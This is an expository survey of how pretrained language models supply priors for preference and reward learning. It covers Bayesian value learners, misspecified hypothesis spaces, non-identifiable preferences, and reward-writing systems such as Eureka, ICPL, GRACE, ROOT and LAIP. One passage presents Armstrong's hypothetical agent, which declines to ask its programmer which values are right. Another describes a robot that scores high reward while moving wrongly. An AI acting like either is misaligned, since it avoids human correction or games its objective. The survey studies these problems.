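# Pretrained language models as priors over human preferences and rewards

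## Why an agent that learns preferences needs a prior

Preference learning is the part of artificial intelligence that studies programs that infer what a person wants from what the person does, says or chooses. Its uses range from travel booking to household robots, and some researchers also see it as a way to give very capable AI systems goals that people would endorse. A program that acts on what it has learned is called an agent. Before it has seen any of the person's choices, an agent needs a prior, which is a set of probabilities over the things the person might want. Designers have mostly written the prior by hand or fitted it to records of other people's choices. Since 2023, researchers have also taken it from pretrained language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which are trained on very large amounts of text. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the agent uses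 the prior.

### The Bayesian value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave the formal description that later work builds on. The paper starts from a complaint about reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises a reward signal: the signal is not what people want, so a powerful enough agent would work at cross-purposes to them. Dewey's alternative, the value learner, begins without knowing the right utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is to someone. Its designers specify only what counts as evidence about that function. In slightly lighter notation than the original, the agent chooses

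$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{\text{past}}, a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Here $a$ is an action available to the agent. A history $h$ is a full record of the agent's actions and observations up to some future horizon, and $h_{\text{past}}$ is the part that has already happened. $P(h \mid h_{\text{past}}, a)$ is the probability of that history if the agent now does $a$. $U$ is one candidate utility function, $U(h)$ is the score it assigns to $h$, and $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right candidate given $h$. The inner sum averages the candidates' scores for one history, the outer sum averages over histories, and "arg max" selects the action with the highest result. With an empty history, $P(U \mid h)$ is $P(U)$, the prior.

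Evidence enters by Bayes' rule. If $D$ is some observed behaviour, then

$$P(U \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid U)\,P(U)}{\sum_{U'} P(D \mid U')\,P(U')}$$

where $P(D \mid U)$, the likelihood, is how probable the behaviour would be if $U$ were right, and the result is the posterior. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use this update with rewards as the evidence. They note that human actions can take the place of rewards, which turns the scheme into inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a reward function from behaviour.

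Dewey's formula gives the agent a reason to ask questions, because the agent weighs the candidates by what it will know at the end of each history rather than by what it knows now. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with an agent that is split evenly between valuing cake and valuing death, and that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. If the agent uses its present half-and-half values, asking its programmer which is right has an expected utility of 1 and acting without asking has 1.5, so it does not ask. If it uses the values it will hold after the answer, asking has an expected utility of 2, so it asks.

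Suppose an assistant books journeys for a woman it has never dealt with. It considers three candidate utility functions, in which she cares about price, time or comfort, and its prior gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For a long trip, three options have the following utilities under each candidate.

| | Prior | Coach | Flight | Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.6 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
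| Time | 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Comfort | 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Expected utility before any evidence | | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Expected utility after one observation | | 3.3 | 5.6 | 6.4 |

With no evidence, the assistant books the coach. It then sees her pay extra for the train on a short route where the coach takes just as long. That choice has likelihood 0.2 if she cares about price, 0.5 if she cares about time and 0.9 if she cares about comfort. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.12, 0.15 and 0.09, and dividing each by their sum, 0.36, gives a posterior of about 0.33, 0.42 and 0.25. The assistant now books the train for the long trip. Time is the most likely of the three and would favour the flight, but the train does tolerably well whichever she cares about.

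The assistant chose the first booking from its prior alone. If the designers had started with equal weights, the train would have scored highest from the start, with 6.7 against 5.0 for the flight and 3.3 for the coach. The two assistants would soon have converged with more observations, but that helps little when nobody can undo the first action.

### When the right answer is not on the list

A prior's support is the set of candidates to which it gives more than zero probability. Evidence can only move probability among these candidates. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the likelihood, so a candidate that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever the person does.

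Suppose the traveller cares about her carbon emissions, which no candidate mentions, and so takes the train in 70 per cent of the short-route choices. Starting again from the original weights, the assistant gives time a probability of 0.85 after ten choices, seven of them trains, and above 0.999 after a hundred choices, seventy of them trains. Now nearly certain that she cares about time, it books her on the flight, which is very likely the worst of the three options for emissions.

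The posterior favours time because, of the candidates, time predicts the traveller's choices most accurately. Accuracy here is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of an observation and the probability the candidate gives it. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a textbook, shows that after $t$ observations the odds of candidate A over candidate B are roughly the prior odds times $e^{t(D_B - D_A)}$, where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are their divergences. For the traveller, the divergences are 0.08 for time, 0.15 for comfort and 0.58 for price. Over a hundred choices, the gap of 0.07 between time and comfort multiplies the odds of time over comfort by more than a thousand. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that, under suitable conditions, the posterior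 also concentrates around whatever in the support has the smallest divergence from the truth when there are infinitely many candidates. The candidate that best predicts past choices can still make poor recommendations.

A learner can also grow more confident in a hypothesis that fits the data poorly. The textbook describes a learner that expects one signal to make up either a fixed majority or a fixed minority of what it sees. If it then sees only that signal, its belief in the majority hypothesis approaches certainty, even though the sequence becomes less and less probable under that hypothesis.

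Robots have the same problem. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a person pushes a robot arm down so that it carries cups closer to the table, but none of the robot's candidate objectives includes distance to the table. Ordinary methods treat the push as evidence about which candidate is right, without checking whether any of them is right. The paper's method also estimates $\beta$, which measures how closely the person's behaviour follows a candidate objective. At $\beta = 0$ the person is modelled as acting at random, and larger values mean her choices are closer to optimal for that objective. If only low values of $\beta$ fit for every candidate, the candidates probably leave out something she cares about.

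This can signal that a candidate is missing, but it does not supply one. Bobu and colleagues also concede that a robot may mistake a missing candidate for slight noise in the person's behaviour. For example, if time were the right candidate, the traveller would pick the train half the time, and she would pick it at least seven times in ten about 17 per cent of the time by chance, so the agent would notice nothing wrong until much later.

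### What behaviour leaves open

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that a very long list and a great deal of data cannot solve these problems by themselves, because what people do depends on two hidden things. One is the reward function $R$, which scores what they do and where they end up. The other is what the paper calls a planner, $p$, the decision procedure, including its biases, that turns a reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting policy $\pi = p(R)$, the rule for what the person does in each situation.

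For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward. To separate this problem from a lack of data, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent already knows the person's policy perfectly, so further observation adds nothing. They also use an earlier result to show that, whatever the agent does, some reward function remains possible under which it loses at least half as much as it could in the worst case.

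The usual answer in science is to prefer the simplest explanation, and the main result of the paper is that simplicity does not help here. Three absurd explanations fit any behaviour:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner just produces the behaviour.
- The person wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and she picks the best action every time.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what she does, and she picks the worst action every time.

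A short program can build each of these explanations from the policy, which any explanation has to contain anyway, so they are all close to the simplest possible. A sensible explanation has to contain more information, such as how strongly irrelevant numbers sway what someone will pay, and why they seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. The sensible explanation also has a reversed version, in which the person has the opposite goals and pursues them in the opposite way. This version fits the person's behavior equally well and is about equally simple.

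The argument has weaknesses. It measures an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. That length depends on the programming language, so the theorems require a "reasonable" one. The claim that sensible explanations are more complex rests on qualitative arguments, and Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture. The reversal requires much less, only a language that can express "minus" in little code.

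The likelihoods of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in the worked example already assume a planner, namely a traveller who mostly picks what suits her. If we assumed instead that she reliably picks what she dislikes, the same ticket would be evidence that she hates comfort. Most inverse reinforcement learning makes the first assumption explicit by taking the probability of an action to rise exponentially with its value. This works well on many well-specified problems but goes wrong when people err systematically, because the method treats a repeated mistake as a preference.

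Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" that it cannot get from observation alone. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They add that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish. Written language is an attractive place to look for them because people constantly write down such judgements. The theorem still holds, because somebody has to assume that what people write about each other's aims is a fair guide to those aims.

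### Where the prior can come from

The simplest source of a prior is a designer-listed set, a fixed list of candidates with weights that the designers choose. Everitt and Hutter used one in a toy experiment, with ten utility functions built from a constant, a straight line and a sine wave, and gave the simpler ones more weight. Such a list is easy to inspect, but it assigns zero probability to any candidate the designers didn't think to include. Everitt and Hutter described how to specify the prior robustly as an open question.

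An uninformed prior spreads its probability widely and favours no direction of preference. Modellers usually place it on the coefficients of a choice model, a formula that predicts choices from weighted attributes such as price and travel time. This leads to odd first guesses, because before any evidence the prior assigns the same probability to a traveller liking higher prices as to her disliking them.

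Other people's choices can provide a better starting point. A hierarchical Bayes prior bases its initial estimate of a new person's preferences on the pattern in what earlier users chose on the same task, and can adjust for known characteristics of the person. This requires records of those earlier choices, which a new service does not have. *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a paper on preference elicitation, compares both options with asking a language model, which needs no such records. All three address the cold start problem, in which an agent must act for someone whose choices it has never observed.

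A language model can supply a prior in three ways. It can propose hypotheses, such as that some travellers care about emissions. It can weight hypotheses already on the list, for example by giving price a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.6 when told that the traveller's employer pays. Or it can provide starting values for a preference model. For example, it might estimate, with a margin of error, that she would pay 20 euros to save an hour, and the program would convert that estimate into coefficients. Only proposing hypotheses can widen the prior's support. Better weights and starting values speed up learning among the hypotheses the agent already has, but they would not have helped the traveller who cared about emissions.

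### How to score a prior

A prior makes forecasts, so researchers can check it against what people then choose. Three measures recur in this literature.

A prior is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Suppose the prior gives each of 200 new travellers a 70 per cent chance of choosing the train. If about 140 choose it, the prior is well calibrated at that level; if 104 do, it is overconfident. A calibrated prior can still be of little use. For example, a prior that gives every traveller the population average is calibrated but provides no information about how travellers differ.

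Coverage applies the same idea to ranges. It is the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. If a prior gives each of 40 travellers a 95 per cent interval for what she would pay to save an hour, about 38 of the true amounts should fall inside. If only 24 do, coverage is 60 per cent and the intervals are much too narrow. An agent with such a prior will be slow to correct its estimates when evidence contradicts them.

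Log-loss scores each forecast by minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so lower is better. Suppose two priors each predict ten choices between two options and favour the right one nine times. The prior that always gives its favoured option 80 per cent has an average loss of 0.36. The prior that always gives it 99 per cent has an average loss of 0.47, nearly all of it from the one wrong prediction. A prior that gives zero probability to something that then happens has an infinite loss.

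## Language models that score behaviour or write reward functions

An early approach used the language model itself as the reward function. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained agents on rewards from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. They reasoned that a model trained on so much text already had "commonsense priors about human behavior", so a user could convey an objective with a few examples or a single phrase.

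### GPT-3 as the reward function

Each time the agent finishes an episode, which is one full run of the task, a program joins four pieces of text into a prompt:

1. a description of the task;
2. the user's objective, as a few examples or a short description;
3. an account of what the agent just did;
4. a question asking whether that behaviour meets the objective.

GPT-3 outputs yes or no, a short script converts that to 1 or 0, and the agent learns from the number as it would from any other reward.

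One test was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split, with both getting nothing if it is rejected. The agent played the responder for users with different rules, such as rejecting any share below 30 per cent or below 60 per cent. Given ten labelled splits, GPT-3 labelled new splits about as accurately as a small supervised model trained on the same labels. Given one labelled split and a short explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate, while the supervised model, which could not take text as input, became less accurate. When Kwon and colleagues removed the explanation, GPT-3's accuracy fell by an average of 31.67 percentage points.

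The explanation mattered because one example doesn't determine a user's threshold. If a user rejects a 20 per cent share, her threshold could be 30 per cent or 60 per cent. Without the explanation, GPT-3's answer depends on its prior over people's thresholds, and the fall in accuracy suggests that this prior predicted individual users' thresholds poorly.

In the matrix games, the researchers gave GPT-3 no examples. They listed the four outcomes of a two-player game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and asked which satisfied a well-known objective, such as the greatest total welfare or equal rewards. GPT-3 labelled outcomes correctly 61 per cent of the time, against 19 per cent when the prompt named no objective. Accuracy fell for most objectives when the researchers shuffled the payoffs so that the games no longer looked familiar. They suspect the standard versions were in GPT-3's training data.

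The hardest test was a negotiation over books, hats and balls, in which the agent had to bargain in a given style, such as stubborn or competitive. GPT-3 labelled 90 per cent of negotiations correctly from three examples with explanations, compared with 50 per cent for the supervised model, which would have needed hundreds more examples to match GPT-3. In a pilot study, ten people chose a style and supplied their own examples. They rated the resulting agents 3.72 out of 5 on average for matching that style, compared with 1.56 for agents trained on the same examples with the labels reversed.

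Across the three tasks, agents trained with GPT-3's rewards were more accurate than the baselines by an average of 35 percentage points. The baseline in the matrix games was the prompt without an objective. The gains over supervised learning, 23 points in the Ultimatum Game and 47 in the negotiation, also average 35.

GPT-3's verdict comes without a degree of belief, which is a serious gap in a prior. Kwon and colleagues ran the model at temperature 0, where it nearly always returns its most probable answer, and the script kept only the yes or no. They list this as a limitation and suggest using the probabilities the model gives to its words. The method also needs a judgement for each new behaviour, which can require a very large number of model calls in tasks that take millions of steps.

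### Eureka's search for a reward program

A program that computes the reward avoids repeated calls to the language model, which has to write the program only once. In *EUREKA*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 search for good reward functions for simulated robots, writing them in Python over several rounds.

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward function. The code shows which variables, such as fingertip positions, a reward can use.
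2. It writes 16 candidate programs independently of one another. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate controller on each working program.
4. A fitness function, $F$, scores the trained controllers, and Eureka keeps the program behind the best one.
5. An automatic summary, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection, lists how $F$ and each component of the winning reward changed during training. GPT-4 receives the summary along with the program and writes the next 16 candidates.

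Eureka runs five searches for each task, and each search lasts five rounds. The summary helps because a single score cannot show which component of a reward caused a failure. When Ma and colleagues left the summary out on nine tasks, the average score fell by 28.6 per cent.

Eureka's rewards outperformed human-written ones on 83 per cent of 29 tasks involving ten kinds of robot, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. The human-written rewards were strong competition because they came from the researchers who had designed the tasks, and the training settings suited them. The 83 per cent appears to include ties, since in the detailed results Eureka matched or beat the human-written rewards on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other. GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because both benchmarks came out around or after the end date of its training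 data.

What Eureka is looking for, however, is

$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R} F(A(R))$$

where $R$ is a reward program and $A(R)$ is the controller that training on $R$ produces. The benchmark's designers supply $F$. On the two-handed manipulation tasks, for example, it simply checks whether the robot succeeded. The goal is therefore in the system before GPT-4 writes anything, and the reward program is a training aid that gives the robot more frequent guidance towards that goal. Dewey's value learner is uncertain about the utility function itself, whereas Eureka treats $F$ as known and searches for a good way to teach it.

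Most of the rewards it found correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, and a few correlated negatively yet trained much better controllers. This mismatch doesn't matter when the rewards are used only for training, but it means the winning program can't be read as a description of what the designers value.

Ma and colleagues concede that $F$ may not match what people intend, so they replaced the automatic summary with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. The person asked for a safer, more stable gait. A large majority of 20 viewers preferred the resulting gait to Eureka's original best, although the humanoid ran a little slower.

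In Text2Reward, a system from about the same time, a language model writes a reward program from a compact representation of the environment and can then revise it in response to human feedback (as described in Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*).

### Letting people or demonstrations choose

*ICPL* (in-context preference learning; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaces $F$ with a person's choices. In each of five rounds, a language model writes six reward programs, the system trains a controller on each, and a person watches the six resulting videos and picks the best and the worst. The model receives the programs behind those two videos, along with training records, and writes the next six. Picking the best and worst of six takes nine pairwise comparisons, and choosing among the five round winners takes four, so a full search takes 49 comparisons.

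Older preference-based methods start with no knowledge of the task and train a neural network on the comparisons. Yu and colleagues tested three of them on nine simulated tasks, giving them up to 15,000 comparisons. Every method got the same score on the two easiest tasks. ICPL scored higher on the other seven with 49 comparisons, and Yu and colleagues estimate that it needs at least 30 times fewer comparisons than the older methods. The table shows scores for four of those seven tasks. Higher is better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

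| | Ant | Humanoid | Shadow Hand | Allegro Hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best older method, 15,000 comparisons | 8.54 | 6.16 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 30 programs, no feedback to the model | 9.35 | 8.31 | 9.48 | 23.88 |
| ICPL, 49 comparisons | 12.04 | 9.23 | 13.23 | 25.03 |
| Eureka, six programs per round | 10.86 | 9.06 | 11.53 | 25.25 |

Most of the saving seems to come from the language model's initial knowledge of what a good reward looks like, and the preferences add a smaller improvement. In the second row, the best of 30 programs written with no feedback beat every older method on all seven harder tasks. Somebody still has to pick the best program, but this takes only 29 comparisons.

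Two features of the experiment inflate these numbers. Each score is the best of five runs, and a program rather than a person picked the best and worst candidates, using their true task scores, which the language model never received. When volunteers made the choices on five of the tasks, ICPL's average gain over the no-feedback version fell from about 27 per cent to about 18 per cent, and on two tasks it was only about 1 per cent.

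Human choice was more useful where nobody had a formula for measuring success. When the language model was asked to make a humanoid robot jump like a person, it mostly produced rewards that led the robot to lift one leg and push off with the other. A volunteer rejected these attempts in the first round and chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and leaning forward to jump. The paper's first version, *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), reports that 17 of 20 viewers preferred the result to the best jump obtained without feedback.

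That success depended on a two-legged attempt appearing early enough for the volunteer to choose it. Yu and colleagues observe that results depend on how varied the first reward programs are, and they list as a limitation that this variety comes only from the language model.

People can also show what they want. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, return to inverse reinforcement learning, with a language model writing the candidate rewards. The model receives recordings of an expert and of an agent acting at random, without a description of the task, and writes programs that should score the expert's states higher. The fitness of a program $r$ is

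$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim S_e}[\log D_r(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim S_n}[\log(1 - D_r(s))], \qquad D_r(s) = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $S_e$ contains the expert's states and $S_n$ the others, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the current agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. $D_r(s)$ estimates the probability that state $s$ came from the expert. The system shows the language model states that a program scores badly, and the model revises the code. In some tasks, an agent then trains on the best program, and the system adds the agent's behaviour to the non-expert examples, which exposes loopholes in the reward.

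Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on three benchmarks. In BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with doors, keys and coloured objects, eight expert recordings per task were enough for GRACE to write rewards that ranked every expert state above every non-expert state. Agents trained on a single reward for many tasks succeeded 92 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for agents trained on the true reward and 31 per cent for GAIL, an established imitation method, with 2,000 recordings per task.

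The results on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, were more mixed. GRACE came close to the true reward on some simulated bodies, but on the humanoid it scored about 5,900 at best, while GAIL scored about 6,500 with 200 recordings. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model handles the long lists of numbers that describe a complex body poorly. On Android phones, GRACE used 8 to 12 recordings of each task to learn rewards for setting a timer and for running and pausing a stopwatch.

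Some of these results may reflect the language models' familiarity with the tasks. Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on new BabyAI levels that were absent from public code. On one level, GRACE's agents succeeded 35 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for agents trained on the true reward. On another, both succeeded only 9 per cent of the time. This is too little evidence to be conclusive, but it is consistent with the fall in GPT-3's accuracy on shuffled games.

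GRACE also has the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, since it assumes the expert's behaviour shows what the expert wants. BabyAI cannot test that assumption because its expert is a program that solves the levels optimally. In the Android tasks, the language model could discard recorded steps it judged unnecessary, and that judgement acts as a normative assumption about which parts of a person's behaviour reveal her goal.

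One can test the language model's contribution directly by keeping the learning method fixed and changing only the starting candidates. *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (Clark, Hejna and Sadigh, 2025) does this with a four-legged robot. Five numbers define the reward: a target speed, a target pitch and a choice among three gaits. Given a request for "happy" movement, for example, GPT-4 proposes several sets of these numbers, a user ranks the resulting movements, and the program fits a final set to the ranking.

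In simulation, Clark and colleagues measured the squared distance between the learned numbers and those an expert had chosen for five emotions. The average error was 0.223 when the method started from GPT-4's candidates, 0.455 when it started from random candidates, and 0.821 when GPT-4 chose the numbers without any ranking. GPT-4's guesses were therefore more useful as starting points than as final answers. When five people described their own behaviours and ranked four candidates each, they preferred the combined method to its rivals about 77 per cent of the time.

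The language model only selects which gaits the user will compare, although Clark and colleagues describe it as a "high-information" prior. Once the user has ranked the gaits, the fitting formula gives GPT-4's proposals no extra weight. The designers also fixed the five numbers in advance, so the robot cannot learn a preference about noise, for example, however many gaits the user ranks.

### Reward writing in 2026

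Better language models have improved the reward programs but have not closed the gap between a stated goal and an intended one. In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) still select rewards with a fitness function supplied in advance. They reran Eureka with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, on 17 robot tasks. Robots trained with its rewards nearly solved some tasks but scored only 0.12 out of 1 on stacking blocks. On several other tasks, results varied widely between training runs that used the same reward. MLREF, which stores successful reward components and reuses them, raised the block-stacking score to 0.31. When they used the older GPT-4o instead, MLREF's average performance on three tasks fell to 41 per cent of the original, so the quality of the search depends heavily on the model that proposes the rewards.

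Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, study behaviour that is easier to recognise than to define. A robot dog told to trot may pull itself along with its front legs and drag the hind ones, yet still collect a high reward for moving forward. In ROOT, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the rewards, and a second model watches videos of the trained robot and describes what is wrong. Sadikoglu and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rerun two older systems, Eureka and Text2Reward, on the same seven tasks. The older systems remain competitive on a trot, where Eureka's robot scored 80 per cent for correct movement and ROOT's scored 87. On a canter, a less regular three-beat gait, Eureka scored 1 per cent, Text2Reward 68 and ROOT 70.

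The video model can replace a human viewer only to the extent that its judgement is sound. Sadikoglu and colleagues also had a panel of such models grade the finished behaviours, and the panel gave a rival system's trot 3.94 out of 5 even though it scored zero for correct movement.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) goes furthest in removing people from reward design. Its method, LEARN-Opt, uses language models to write both the rewards and the measures of success, working only from text descriptions of the task and the system to be controlled. It found controllers as good as Eureka's or better, though the average candidate failed and the method needed several runs. The user gives no evidence of what she wants beyond her description, so if the model misinterprets it, the same error can affect both the rewards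 and the measures used to choose among them.

### Programs as samples from a prior

Let $q(R)$ be the probability that a language model writes reward program $R$ given a task description and the environment's details. Before anyone has given feedback on any behaviour, $q$ reflects what the model's training makes likely for such a task. In that sense $q$ is a prior, and each program in the first batch is a sample from it.

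Samples are all that Bayes' rule needs. Given $K$ independent programs $R_1, \dots, R_K$ and some evidence $D$ about the person, such as her choices between videos, the posterior weight of each program is approximately

$$w_i = \frac{P(D \mid R_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(D \mid R_j)}$$

The formula omits the prior because programs that are more probable under $q$ already appear more often in the sample. An agent could use these weights to average over the programs, as Dewey's value learner averages over utility functions.

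None of the systems described so far does this. GRACE comes closest, since it picks programs to revise with probability proportional to $e^{f(r)}$, which behaves much like a likelihood. But it discards the weaker programs and returns only one at the end. Eureka and ICPL keep only the best program from each round. An agent that is certain of a single reward function has no reason to ask the user anything. Programs written after the first round are also no longer samples from the prior, because the model wrote them in response to feedback. Weighting them by the same feedback would count it twice.

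Explicit weights are also hard to recover from the model. It assigns a probability to every text it produces, but many texts express the same reward, for instance with the variables renamed, so the probability of a text is not the probability of a preference. The spread of $q$ also depends on the temperature setting, so part of the prior's apparent confidence comes from the designer's choice. Kwon and colleagues used a temperature of 0, which puts nearly all the probability on one answer, and Sadikoglu and colleagues used 0.7 for writing rewards.

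Yang and colleagues get closer to explicit weights by sampling a batch of reward programs and scoring each component's uncertainty as the share of programs that lack a close match for it. A penalty for jerky movement that appears in 12 of 16 programs has an uncertainty of 0.25. They treat common components as more reliable, but find that rare ones sometimes contain the new ideas that help most. The score reflects how often the model suggests a component, and they did not check it against what people prefer. Other systems have the model list guesses about a person's goals and attach a probability to each.

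Sampling also does not guarantee that the right reward will appear. An agent can choose only among programs that the model has written, even though the support of $q$ is enormous because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any program. If each independent sample has probability $p$ of rewarding what the person cares about, the chance that at least one of $K$ samples does so is $1 - (1 - p)^K$. With $p$ at 5 per cent, a batch of 16 succeeds 56 per cent of the time. With $p$ at one in a thousand, even 80 samples, as many as Eureka generates in five rounds, succeed only about 8 per cent of the time.

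More samples can raise those odds, but a reward program can use only the variables that the environment makes available. If the traveller's booking software does not record emissions, no program the model writes for it can reward a low-emission trip.

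## Language models that list and weigh guesses about what a person wants

A language model can write a guess about a person's goals as a sentence rather than a program, such as "she prefers low-emission trips", and attach a probability to it. It can also use general knowledge to rate a train as a better fit for this guess than a flight, even if the booking software records no emissions. These estimates provide the priors and likelihoods for Bayes' rule.

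### The restaurant example

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, built a system of this kind called LAIP. Inverse planning means working backwards from what people do to the beliefs and desires behind it. LAIP has four steps:

1. The language model lists hypotheses about a person's preferences and gives each a prior probability.
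2. For each hypothesis, it considers the person's situation, including what he can see, and estimates how likely he is to take each possible action.
3. The person acts, and a program applies Bayes' rule to the list.
4. The posterior becomes the prior for the next action.

In the main test, a simulated diner walks through connected rooms with a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant. Restaurants are nearly always open, but he can't tell whether one is open until he sees it. He passes the Chinese restaurant and goes on until he sees the Japanese one. Then he turns back and eats at the Chinese restaurant, although he could have eaten Mexican food instead.

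If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the person probably likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. If it was open, he probably has no strong preference. The table applies LAIP's arithmetic to three hypotheses, with equal priors and invented likelihoods.

| | Passes the Chinese restaurant | Turns back, Japanese closed | Turns back, Japanese open | Posterior if closed | Posterior if open |
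|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese first, then Chinese | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Chinese first | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| No strong preference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.74 |

The diner takes the same walk in both cases. The conclusions differ only because someone who loves Japanese food would turn back from a closed restaurant but not from an open one.

In Study 1, GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses, and Gelpí and colleagues gave them equal weight. When the Japanese restaurant was closed, LAIP gave the correct ordering a posterior probability of 48.4 per cent. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for the posterior directly, it gave that ordering 1.2 per cent, below its prior of 5 per cent. When the restaurant was open, LAIP gave the ordering only 0.3 per cent and put 41.8 per cent on three hypotheses describing a weak or inconsistent preference.

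Study 2 used ten walks, seven language models and a fixed list of hypotheses. Gelpí and colleagues compared the models' posteriors with those of an exact Bayesian program, which assumes that the diner almost always takes the most efficient route to his favourite restaurant. The table shows the correlations for three of the models, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| | A program applies Bayes' rule | The language model does the arithmetic | The language model answers directly |
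|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| LLaMA 3-8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | −0.11 |

Breaking the problem into steps helped every model, and the weaker ones also needed a program to do the arithmetic.

The two studies can't show whether generated hypotheses are better than designer-written ones. In Study 1, too, every method received the same list, and the equal weights kept the language model's prior out of the main results. Both studies therefore test the likelihoods and the updating. Study 1 shows that GPT-4o can write a list containing the right answer, but three cuisines have only six strict orderings, so a designer could have listed them all. A proper comparison would apply the same updating to generated and designer-written lists, for people whose preferences the designers had not anticipated.

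In a more open-ended test from the paper, an agent must work out what food a colleague, Alice, likes so that it can book her birthday dinner. Alice is a language model with assigned tastes. In three of four scenes she eats something other than her favourites, for instance because she is ill or in a small town with few options. LAIP put about 37 per cent of its probability on Thai and Indian food, two of her real favourites. When the language model answered directly, it put less than 5 per cent on them and 62 per cent on comfort food, cheap meals and home cooking.

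This is a single scenario, and its hypotheses overlap. Alice can love both Thai and Indian food, but the posterior divides probability between them, so neither figure is the chance that she likes that cuisine. The list also includes a catch-all hypothesis that her favourite is something "completely unexpected", which ended with a probability of 5.7 per cent. This reserves some probability for whatever the list leaves out, but it does not identify a restaurant for the agent to book.

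### Discarding guesses

LAIP keeps all its hypotheses to the end, which takes many model calls. *AutoToM*, a system by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), saves computation by discarding some early. Given a story and a question about someone in it, a language model proposes a few values for each hidden variable, such as the person's goal, what she has seen and what she believes. The system then estimates the probabilities linking these variables by asking the language model whether a statement is likely or unlikely. It drops any hypothesis that includes a very improbable link, such as a man in the bathroom seeing inside the kitchen microwave, and applies Bayes' rule to the rest.

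Across five benchmarks, AutoToM answered 80.9 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 63.4 per cent for GPT-4o, the language model it runs on. One benchmark, MMToM-QA, includes questions about the goals of people searching an apartment for objects. On these questions, AutoToM scored 62 per cent, LAIP using GPT-4 scored 68, and people scored 74. On their own, GPT-4 scored 34 and GPT-4o scored 32.

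Discarding hypotheses did not lower accuracy on average. Without that step, accuracy was 80.2 per cent and the system used 53 per cent more tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. However, Zhang and colleagues did not measure the effect of discarding a correct hypothesis. Most of the questions were also multiple-choice, so the system was given the possible answers, which an agent learning someone's preferences would not have.

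Wrongly discarding a hypothesis has the same effect as giving it a prior of zero. If the program in the restaurant example drops "Japanese first" before the walk, it ends up assigning 85 per cent probability to "no strong preference" and 15 per cent to "Chinese first". As a partial remedy, Gelpí and colleagues suggest keeping only a few hypotheses at a time but having the language model propose revisions as evidence arrives.

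AutoToM also decides how much evidence to consider by how certain its answer is. It starts with the latest action and a few hidden variables, and adds more only while this measure stays below a threshold:

$$U = -H - 0.02\,m$$

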